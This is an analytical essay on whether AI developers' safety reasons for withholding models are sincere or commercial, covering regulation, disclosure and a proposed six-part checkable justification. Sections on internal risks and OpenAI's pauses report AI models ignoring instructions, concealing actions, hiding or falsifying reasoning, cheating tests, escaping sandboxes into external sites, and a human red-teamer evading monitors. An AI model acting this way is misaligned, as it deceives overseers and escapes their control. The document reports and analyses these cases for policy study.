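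The reply is fairly convincing for the dangers that these invited testers examined. It is less convincing for claims that a model is too dangerous for ordinary customers or that a rival would misuse it, because those depend on judgements about people, not just the model's scores. The drawback is also greater when a company restricts the whole model than when it publishes most of it, because full restriction leaves outsiders with nothing of their own to compare with the developer's account.

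### Bootleggers and Baptists

Developers can also seek laws that restrict everyone. The economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such laws often have two different groups of supporters. Some American states required bars and liquor stores to close on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed legal competition for a day. Regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to enforce.

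Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In the 1970s he had reviewed proposed regulations for the government, expecting to teach regulators some economics and to find businesses grateful for the help. But the industry representatives he met did not always oppose expensive rules, and sometimes feared losing them. An established company can benefit from a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens new competitors more.

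People who support a restriction for safety and people who support it for profit do not want quite the same law. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle pointed out that bootleggers would not support a ban on drinking on Sundays, because they wanted to limit competition, not consumption. One of his examples is a 1977 American clean-air law that required new coal-fired power stations to install expensive equipment to clean their smoke, even if they burned cleaner coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States and most environmental groups were delighted. Companies that mined cleaner coal in the west lost their advantage, and some people who cared about clean air had no reason to be pleased. Yandle advised looking at the details of a law, such as whether it prescribes a technology or is easier on existing companies than on new ones.

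A dispute in the summer of 2026 shows how the theory applies to AI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Axios reported that Anthropic was the only leading developer to decline.

In this case both sides had potential bootleggers, who stood to profit, and potential Baptists, who had sincere motives. Open models are cheap substitutes for the access that Anthropic sells, so restricting them would protect its prices. Nvidia sells chips, and a good free model gives more companies a reason to buy some. The people who warn that criminals could strip the safeguards from an open model may be as sincere as the people who value open models because anyone can study them.

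Commercial interest does not explain why Anthropic alone did not sign, however. Google and OpenAI signed, though they also earn money from closed models and would have gained from restrictions. OpenAI's interests may have been more mixed, because it publishes some open models. But the comparison suggests that Anthropic acted at least partly on conviction, or was more willing than its rivals to be unpopular.

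Amodei's position is also milder than that of someone seeking a ban for profit. He denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban, described less capable open models as "a public good", and argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do little to hinder hostile governments. He did want tighter controls on the advanced chips that reach authoritarian governments. These controls would slow the Chinese developers that dominate open models, which fits both his stated fears and Anthropic's interests.

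Anthropic has also proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models before release, much as the US aviation authority approves aircraft. Suppose screening costs $10 million a model. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue to screen one model, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. Exempting smaller developers, or charging them less, would remove much of the larger company's advantage. A large company's position on such an exemption is therefore better evidence of its motives than its position on regulation in general.

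Anthropic also joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in a petition asking the government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI work. Limits on pace would bind Anthropic too, so they are less likely to serve its commercial interests than rules that restrict only its competitors. But a company that is ahead might welcome a rule that slows everybody, and the petition asked for tools, not for an immediate limit.

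*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the opposite accusation, that Anthropic tried to weaken California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and New York's RAISE Act while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. The measures it allegedly opposed include enforcement before any harm occurs, mandatory safety plans and an independent agency. The post is hostile to Anthropic, but if it is accurate, it counts against the idea that the company wants the strictest possible rules in order to crush its competitors. The alleged conduct would also fit Yandle's observation that businesses care about the details of regulation, since a company can support regulation in principle and resist the clauses that would cost it most.

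Yandle's theory does not imply that a rule is bad because bootleggers support it. He thought that neither moral arguments nor campaign money could usually succeed alone, so safety campaigners who refused all commercial allies might get no law at all. The greater drawback is that such a rule is hard to reform. Yandle warned that once a rule becomes part of a political bargain, those who profit from it will defend it. If open models turn out to be less dangerous than campaigners feared, or attackers get the same abilities elsewhere, the campaigners may lose interest in a restriction long before the companies do.

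### Warnings and public trust

If developers profit from warning that their models are dangerous, they may issue more false warnings, which gives people less reason to believe the true ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 new models are dangerous. Developers that gain nothing from warnings might issue them for 18 of the dangerous models and, by mistake, for 8 of the 80 safe ones. A person who hears a warning should then be 69% confident that the model is dangerous. If warnings bring in publicity and investment, developers might issue them for the same 18 dangerous models and 48 of the safe ones, and that confidence should fall to 27%.

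Readers of an announcement cannot tell whether a developer is exaggerating a model's dangers, so exaggeration by some developers makes honest ones less credible. OpenAI probably did some of this damage in 2019, when it warned that GPT-2 could be misused and then found very little misuse. Broken commitments can also damage credibility. After Anthropic amended a central principle of its safety policy, Khlaaf, as quoted by the AI Now Institute, said that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

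A government, like the public, may doubt a company's reassurances as well as its warnings. A company that had spent the spring describing the dangers of such models was poorly placed in June to persuade officials that Fable 5 was under control, even if its technical argument was right.

Amodei rejects the idea that warnings have caused the public's distrust. In a reply to critics in August, quoted by Willison (2026), he accepted that the public has a negative view of AI, but called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry that had been building for decades. He did not think a cheerful advertising campaign would help, because people would see it as deceptive. He thought the fairest criticism was that AI companies, including Anthropic, had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. He also thought that curing cancer would do more for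 trust than talking about it.

This is a plausible account of why many people distrust AI companies, though the passage gives no survey results to support it. It also addresses a different charge from Altman's complaint about "fear-based marketing". Warnings can frighten the public and still impress the banks and investors who matter most to Anthropic's income, so the industry's unpopularity does not show that the warnings are bad for business. Exaggeration can still do harm where distrust is long-standing, because people who already suspect a company's motives need less encouragement to ignore it.

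### When the company believes its reasons

Thompson sympathises with those who call Anthropic's warnings marketing, but he thinks they misunderstand the company. In his view, its safety reasons work because Anthropic does not regard them as justifications. He thinks its leaders sincerely believe that they take the danger of superintelligence more seriously than anyone else, and that this belief excuses many decisions that outsiders find either cynical or naive.

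Thompson argues that a developer that only sells access to a model may never recover its costs, because competitors catch up so quickly. He thinks it does better if people work inside its own products, where they are less likely to leave and where their work supplies data for the next model. He therefore expects Anthropic to offer more of its abilities through products designed for particular kinds of work, to restrict the programming interface that other software companies use, and to explain both changes as safety measures. He also took the hidden limits on rivals as a sign that Anthropic does not think anybody else should be building the most advanced models, and so believes that it should have the final say over AI in general.

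Part of Thompson's argument goes beyond the evidence. Most companies refuse to help their competitors but have no wish to govern the world. Thompson also writes that every policy that follows from Anthropic's mission happens to be great for business, but some have hurt its business. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 after a dispute over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The data-retention rule angered the customers Anthropic most wanted to keep. His prediction that the company would train on their data depended on those customers accepting the rule, and they did not.

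Thompson's worry about sincerity is better founded, because people can come to believe what suits them. He compares Anthropic with Apple, which he says has always presented its self-serving decisions as good for its users, often correctly. He does not mention that a judge accepted some of Apple's security reasons in 2021 and rejected others as pretexts four years later, which supports the comparison. Apple troubles him less because customers can refuse to buy a phone, whereas he thinks superintelligence could rival the power of states.

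Employees who agree with their leaders that a restriction is justified have little reason to object to it. Pressure to change it then has to come from outside the company, as it did with the data-retention rule and the hidden limits on rivals.

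## Does the motive matter if the developer keeps using the model?

A developer that refuses to sell a model usually keeps using it. Anthropic's staff had used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced that it would not release the model to the public, and they kept using it afterwards. Isomorphic Labs used AlphaFold 3 without the limits that other scientists faced. Whether outsiders should care about the developer's motive depends partly on whether the danger comes from customers or from the model itself.

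### Outcome and prediction

One view is that only the outcome counts. A criminal who cannot buy a hacking model cannot attack a hospital with it, whether the developer refused to sell it out of conscience or because it had run out of chips. A government that takes this view can look only at the danger, as the FDA mostly did with Reckitt's Suboxone tablets, and need not investigate a motive it would probably never establish. It also avoids penalising useful caution just because the caution was profitable.

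On the other view, motive matters because it helps predict what the developer will do next. A sincere developer and a cynical one behave alike while safety and profit both favour withholding a model. When safety and profit conflict, the cynical developer is more likely to release the model under pressure from investors, relax a rule that has become expensive, or keep using a model it has good reason to shut down.

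Suppose two invented rival companies, Tarn and Marl, have equally dangerous models, and each expects that withholding its own would prevent $500 million of harm to others. Tarn would give up 50 cents of profit to prevent a dollar of harm, and Marl would give up only 10 cents. Tarn would therefore give up as much as $250 million of profit to withhold its model, and Marl as much as $50 million.

Both companies are short of chips. Selling the new model would bring in $180 million, but it would use chips that already earn $200 million from other products, so release would cost each company $20 million. Both withhold. Each then opens a new data centre and has enough spare chips to earn the full $180 million from release. Marl releases its model, but Tarn still withholds because $180 million is less than $250 million.

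Before the data centres opened, someone who cared only about the outcome would have correctly rated the two companies as equally safe, but that rating would have been a poor way to predict the following year. Motive doesn't fully predict a company's behaviour either, because Tarn would also release the model if it could earn more than $250 million. Someone who can't measure either company's concern for others can still learn a lot by watching for new data centres, because restrictions that depend on a shortage are likely to end when the shortage does.

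### Risks inside the company

Withholding a model protects people from customers who would misuse it. It protects much less against misbehavior by the model itself, such as breaking into computers nobody told it to touch, because the developer's staff still give it work and access to their systems.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the day the company announced Mythos Preview, describes this risk in detail. Staff used the model heavily for programming, producing data and other work that it did largely on its own. Anthropic left risks from outside use out of the assessment because so few outsiders had access, and examined six ways the model could do damage from inside the company. These include deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models, and running an unmonitored copy of itself.

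Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for any earlier model, even though it considered Mythos Preview the best-behaved model it had released. The risk can be higher because a more capable model that staff supervise less closely can do more damage on the rare occasions when it goes wrong. Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions in order to get round a technical obstacle. In fewer than 0.0002% of its responses, it was dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice. A company that requested ten million responses could expect up to 20 of these.

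Other AI systems monitored much of this internal work and passed the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week. An employee of the testing group METR spent three weeks trying to evade the monitors, and the best strategy worked almost every time. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to find that strategy because the model did not know how the monitoring worked. But the model twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs running on Anthropic's computers. The first monitor flagged both incidents, but a later filter kept them from the researchers.

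Withholding a model can make this kind of danger harder to detect. Anthropic trusted earlier models partly because they had shown no warning signs after release. Customers report strange behaviour through feedback buttons, email and social media, and staff and a few dozen partners will notice less than millions of customers would.

In July an unreleased OpenAI system escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models during tests, one by an unreleased model. No customer was involved in these incidents, so refusing to sell the models would not have prevented them.

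### The gain that the developer keeps

The developer also keeps the benefit of the model's work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its main software. Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

Suppose the new model adds $100 million a year to the value of the engineers' work at both Tarn and Marl, and using it internally causes an expected $60 million of harm to outsiders. Tarn counts that harm as $30 million and Marl counts it as $6 million, so both keep using the model. Tarn would stop only if the expected harm rose above $200 million, and Marl only if it rose above $1 billion. Tarn can therefore sincerely refuse to sell the model because it is dangerous while still exposing the public to a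 smaller danger by using it.

Commercial motives are often enough to explain why a company uses a model without selling it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased model that appeared more powerful than Mythos 5. The company said it routinely trained exploratory versions it did not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. But OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that Anthropic would not release the model because of safety concerns. Anthropic had not given Axios that reason. In the same report, the company raised its estimate of the risk that its models would misbehave from "very low" to "low", which may be why the entry attributed the decision to safety.

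Many researchers had predicted this arrangement. In August and September 2025, 17 of the 25 people interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Participants' most common concerns were concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. One thought purely internal use would be a big risk because "there's just less information."

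The sample was small, with 182 people invited, and the researchers used Claude, made by one of the companies under discussion, to categorize some of the answers. Still, the participants attributed internal use to competition and scarce chips more often than to security, so many of them were predicting a commercial decision that would look much like a cautious one.

### What employees told Axios

The Axios investigation of 24 November 2026 found a similar debate inside the companies. Some of the people who spoke to Mills wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to stop training new models altogether, while others thought researchers could still find ways to control them. They worried mostly about the models' own behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at passing them by cheating. Staff have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes as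 it works, but the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Keeping such a model inside the company would not solve either problem. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded to Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's reply concerned only the pace of its releases.

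Employees feared that executives would put profit first, and several also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but they are a small part of two large companies, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher who had the opposite impression of senior staff: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." The researcher thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If that is right, the employees' fear about profit could be justified even though their executives are sincerely worried.

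One proposal is to keep the strongest models in-house and sell products built on them. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) describes it as offering access for work, science and other fields without the model's full power. This would make misuse harder, but it would also let the developer earn money from the model, keep rivals from copying it and continue using it for research. A developer with no interest in safety might therefore choose the same arrangement.

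### OpenAI's pauses

A pause in a company's own work is better evidence of motive than a refusal to sell, because the company gives up research it wants. In 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then gradually restored this work under stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

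OpenAI had been careless beforehand. According to Yang, writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, researchers took about a week to discover the break-in. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had tools that could have detected the model's plans but did not use them in that test because it had underestimated the model.

Some people doubted OpenAI's explanation for the August pause. Liu (2026), in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, quoted online commenters who wondered whether AI companies would start citing safety whenever a training run went badly, since outsiders could hardly tell the difference. OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, up 18% from the first quarter, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion, and some investors were disappointed.

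A disappointing run would explain why OpenAI stopped that run, but not why it also froze many unrelated research tasks or added expensive monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not pass this cost on to customers. Safety was therefore probably a real reason. But another serious break-in could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, so a purely commercial company might have paused as well. The pause was also a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because Altman still expected to release new models soon and thought the pause would affect only later ones.

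On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company planned to release it broadly soon, while limiting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. The August pause therefore gave OpenAI time to improve its safeguards, but the company did not abandon the product.

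The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) explains that an AI agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI ended the run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools. It resumed on 1 October. This pause was broader than the first, although the incident was much less harmful than the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and OpenAI stopped when that assumption failed.

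### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic did not join the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that no pause was necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. The article called this a "script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two companies. But OpenAI had caused the worst known incident, so it had more problems to fix and more reason to be seen fixing them.

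Anthropic had already made a pause less likely. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy the commitment to pause, regardless of what its rivals did, if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Its reason was competition, on the argument that a pause by one careful company could hand the lead to less careful ones. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reported that the company would race its rivals rather than delay risky AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, replied that AI companies had created the race by resisting laws that would have bound them all.

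Anthropic's argument is sound if its rivals would continue, because a pause would then prevent less harm. But we would also expect a company to make this change if its rule had become too expensive. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview in the same month, though its risk assessment suggests that the old rule would not have forced it to stop.

At about the same time, Anthropic did accept a commercial loss on another question, when it lost the Pentagon's business by refusing its demands over military use of Claude. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced hours later that it had a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic gained something from the publicity, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. Its leaders could hardly have counted on that when they refused, so the refusal is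 fairly good evidence that they will sometimes put a principle ahead of revenue.

That evidence concerns what Anthropic will let a customer do, and is weaker evidence of whether it would stop using a model that its own researchers find valuable. Outsiders could at least cite a rule while the commitment to pause was in force, but now they have to predict what Anthropic's leaders would decide. In August, those leaders were relying heavily on Model 2 while admitting that they were less confident in their risk assessment than before.

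## How could a stated safety reason be made checkable?

Outsiders can check a stated safety reason when it contains details that could turn out to be false. If a developer says only that its model is too dangerous to release, nothing that happens later can prove it wrong. Suppose Tarn, the invented company whose model finds flaws in software, withholds its new model and publishes a six-part explanation.

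1. The danger. Criminals with modest skills could use the model to break into hospital networks.
2. The evidence. The model broke into a test copy of a hospital network in seven of ten attempts, and last year's model never managed it.
3. The rule. Tarn's safety framework, published two years ago, rules out selling any model that succeeds more than once in ten attempts.
4. The alternatives. Tarn built a filter, but it stopped only 40% of the attacks.
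5. The end of the restriction. Tarn will sell the model when a filter stops 95% of the attacks.
6. An independent witness. A testing body that Tarn does not pay has seen the data and published its opinion of them.

If Tarn's real difficulty is a shortage of chips, this explanation will eventually embarrass it, because once a filter reaches 95%, Tarn has to sell the model or explain why not. The six parts test whether the danger was a good enough reason to withhold the model, which is often all a government needs to know. They don't reveal Tarn's motive, because a company that would have withheld the model anyway to save money could supply all six honestly.

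For the largest developers, the laws and promises in force in December 2026 cover the six parts unevenly. In the table, "missing" means no law requires the information and developers rarely volunteer it.

| Part of the reason | Model offered to some customers | Model kept inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Required for catastrophic risks | Voluntary |
| Evidence | Required in summary | Required, but only in confidence |
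| Rule | Required for catastrophic risks | Required for catastrophic risks |
| Alternatives rejected | Missing | Missing |
| End of the restriction | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Independent witness | Partly required in Europe, otherwise voluntary | Voluntary |

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they recognise and reduce catastrophic risks, and must justify any important change to it within 30 days. When they offer a new model to outsiders, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. This requirement appears to cover limited releases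 to customers.

The law requires less public disclosure when a developer keeps a model inside the company. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public cannot obtain these summaries through a public-records request.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. This is as close as any American AI rule discussed here comes to banning pretexts, but a developer could still give one without breaking the law. If Tarn says that its model could shut down hospitals, and it could, the statement is true even if Tarn withheld the model for commercial reasons. The state's lawyers would have to argue that Tarn had misdescribed how it manages the risk. The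 law also excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so it would probably protect executives who had convinced themselves of a convenient safety reason.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through particular routes such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's worry about copied voices falls outside it, and hacking that criminals direct a model to do may too. The highest penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at the $16.8 billion of third-quarter revenue that Mowshowitz reports.

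A developer's best-known safety document may not be the one the law enforces. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and the company addresses SB 53 in separate documents. Violating the voluntary policy may therefore not be illegal. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy if its board approves and it publishes the new version with a list of changes. After the February 2026 rewrite, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some observers concluded that developers' safety commitments were worthless.

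The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, and Meta refused. Signatories must decide in advance which risks they will accept. By the time they put a model on the European market, they must give the EU's AI Office a report justifying the remaining risk, and in most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act.

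Signatories also have to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing a model would no longer hold. This is the counterpart of the fifth part of Tarn's explanation. A developer that withholds a model does not have to state when its reason would no longer hold, and a model that never reaches the European market needs no report.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about their models and how they make and sell them. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41. New indicators and newly added companies such as xAI, which scored 14, may explain part of the fall, but some companies also stopped disclosing things they used to publish. OpenAI lost 14 points and Anthropic lost five.

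The index is most relevant to the second and sixth parts of a checkable reason. Developers usually published results from tests of their models' capabilities and risks. They seldom described the methods well enough for others to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. Signatories of the European code scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies.

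Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. The scores date from before SB 53 took effect and before Anthropic began publishing regular risk reports, so the largest developers may disclose more now. The researchers did not expect market pressure alone to improve disclosure on the topics where it was weakest, such as training data and the effects of models after release.

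### Testers and auditors

The UK AI Security Institute, whose tests provided the best outside evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, closely resembles the witness in Tarn's explanation. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it reports what their models can do. It does not publish judgments about whether a developer should have used a filter instead of withholding the model, or when a restriction should end.

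A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that this amounted in practice to licensing. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

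Officials may therefore know how dangerous a withheld model is while the public cannot find out what they tested. Outsiders may also be unable to tell who wanted a delay. OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, and a company with commercial reasons to wait might welcome such a request.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start without agreed standards like the ones financial auditors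 use.

The accord's auditors could help outsiders judge a withheld model if the standards covered decisions to withhold as well as decisions to release, and if the auditors could publish what they found. Under Anthropic's existing policy, a full outside review of a risk report is automatic only if the report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The company decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, so no review was automatic. Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, has also been able to request a review of all or part of a report, but that review may be private.

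The policy also commits the company to a roughly annual third-party review, but only of whether it followed its own main procedures. Neither kind of review would have done much to check Anthropic's stated reason for withholding Mythos Preview, because the policy still sets no threshold for hacking by customers.

Under the policy, outside reviewers may publish criticism of Anthropic but not confidential details "such as model architecture, cost, or size". A reviewer could therefore learn what Mythos Preview cost to run in April but not be allowed to publish the figure.

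### What Anthropic told investors

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it gained investors who are entitled to the truth. It priced the offering at $83 a share on 18 November, and the 980 million shares on sale were worth about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Its prospectus describes how it decides whether to release a model, and *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) summarises the process. Before each release, a team examines whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case, and may delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use based on its assessments.

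Anthropic tells investors about hacking, the danger for which its safety policy sets no threshold. But the terms "case by case" and "may" are compatible with almost any later decision. Of the six parts, the passage includes a named danger and a promise that someone will look for evidence, but no rule and no condition for ending a restriction.

One statement in the prospectus is more specific. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training a new model to protect the model's weights from theft. The company also warned that safety measures might slow it relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A spokesperson had described a similar delay to Axios. The claim is more credible in a prospectus because investors can sue over false statements there, but it concerns a delay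 in training, not in release.

Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, a late draft of the prospectus, carries the standard notice that no regulator, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has judged whether the document is accurate or adequate. But people who buy shares in such an offering can later sue over an untrue or misleading statement if it would have mattered to a reasonable investor, and an honest mistake is generally not a defense for the company.

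This could make securities law more effective against pretexts than SB 53. Suppose Tarn lists its shares, runs short of chips, and tells investors that it is withholding its model to protect hospitals. Tarn's claim about the danger may be true, but the shortage limits everything else Tarn can sell, and investors would have wanted to know about it. They have a financial reason to uncover the commercial motive, and a lawsuit that survives its early stages would give them access to Tarn's documents. But they can sue only if they lose money, and a pretext that keeps the share price high causes shareholders no loss until someone exposes it. Private developers also have no public shareholders to mislead.

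Investors also have little reason to ask about harm to strangers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warned that it might become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because they have become better at concealing their objectives. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about risks to other people, and proposes a second document for the public. The six parts would fit well in such a document, but no law requires one.

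Sharma focuses more on who has the power to delay a profitable launch. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board. On other matters the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing them to overrule the trust with the employees' support. To enforce the trust's terms, an outside investor would need to have held at least 10% of a defined class of voting shares for a year.

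Two of Sharma's proposals for company boards would also help people check a stated reason for withholding a model. The first is that anyone who overrides a pause should record their reasons before the release. A developer could likewise record its reasons for withholding a model, and an auditor could later compare that record with the announcement. The second is that the finance chief should calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Sharma suggests this as a test of whether a company can afford to be careful, but at Tarn the calculation would also contain an estimate of the net commercial gain from release, which outsiders usually lack when they try to infer a motive.

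### The deadline for Mythos Preview

A published rule can be hard to enforce even when it sets a deadline. Anthropic's policy in force from 24 February 2026, the day its staff began using Mythos Preview, required the company to publish a discussion of a new model's risks in two situations. The first was publicly deploying a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. The second was internally using a model that posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, in which case Anthropic had 30 days from "determining" that the model posed such risks. It published the discussion on 7 April.

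*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably broke the first rule. By then, its launch partners, including companies that run much of the internet, had been using the model for several weeks. The policy did not define public deployment, but in its system card Anthropic cited the rule on released models as its reason for publishing the discussion, which suggests that it regarded a limited release as public.

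A commenter who does not work at Anthropic replied that the natural question is whether the general public can use the model, and that the passage in the system card may have been left over from an earlier draft. Others found this reading possible but strained. One was tired of what they saw as Anthropic's habit of implying a promise and later retreating to a narrower one. Anthropic did not reply in the discussion.

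The case under the second rule is less clear. If Anthropic had decided on 24 February that Mythos Preview posed significant extra risks, the discussion was due by 25 March. Publication on 7 April was on time only if the company decided this on 9 March or later, or never did. The policy set no deadline for deciding. Anthropic rated the model's risk of misbehaviour higher than that of earlier models but did not say whether the difference was significant. When the post's writer asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, it answered that there was a strong case for saying the company should have applied the rule, but the writer was less sure.

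The writer thought that the lapse mattered little in itself, but that a company unable to follow its own checklist would probably do worse on harder judgements. This concern is fair, but a dispute over undefined words is weak evidence of bad faith. Anthropic has since revised the rule. For internal models, it now covers two kinds of risk, misbehaviour by the model and automated research, instead of four. The rule still doesn't define public deployment or set a date by which the company must decide, so the same dispute could happen again.

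### Objections to a duty to explain

Fully explaining a restriction could help the people it is meant to stop. If Tarn described the 60% of attacks that its filter missed, criminals would learn how to get past similar filters elsewhere. SB 53 and Anthropic's policy both let developers remove sensitive material if they disclose and justify the removal. Tarn could publish the danger, the rule and when the restriction ends, and show the attacks only to its witness. On the day of the announcement, it could also publish a cryptographic hash of its full decision record, as Anthropic did for unrepaired software flaws. An auditor could later use the hash to check that nobody had rewritten the record, but not that the record was candid.

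Trade secrets are harder to handle, because the figures a developer most wants to hide, such as what a model costs to run, bear directly on its motive. An auditor could see them and publish only a conclusion, for example that the company expected release to be profitable. Competitors would learn something from that, but much less than from the cost per token.

Outsiders then have to trust the auditor, whom the developer usually chooses and pays. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve the choice. The policy also discourages choosing reviewers whose revenue and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, that would allow a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers, though Anthropic also asks more generally for reviewers with reasons to be candid. Government institutes do not need these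 fees, but they rely on developers for access and may hesitate to offend them. A regulator could assign auditors instead, but the developer would still have plenty of influence over what the auditor sees.

The most serious objection is that a duty to justify withholding would push developers to release. In the simple model of the decision, a developer withholds when the harm, weighted by its concern for others, exceeds the commercial gain from release, or *wH* > *G*. If explaining the decision costs *c* in legal fees, exposed secrets and the risk of penalties, the condition becomes

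*wH* > *G* + *c*

In the earlier example, where the harm was $500 million, the developer withheld the model if *w* was above 0.4. When *c* is $50 million, it withholds only if *w* is above 0.5. A developer with a *w* of 0.45 would have withheld the model before the duty existed and would now release it.

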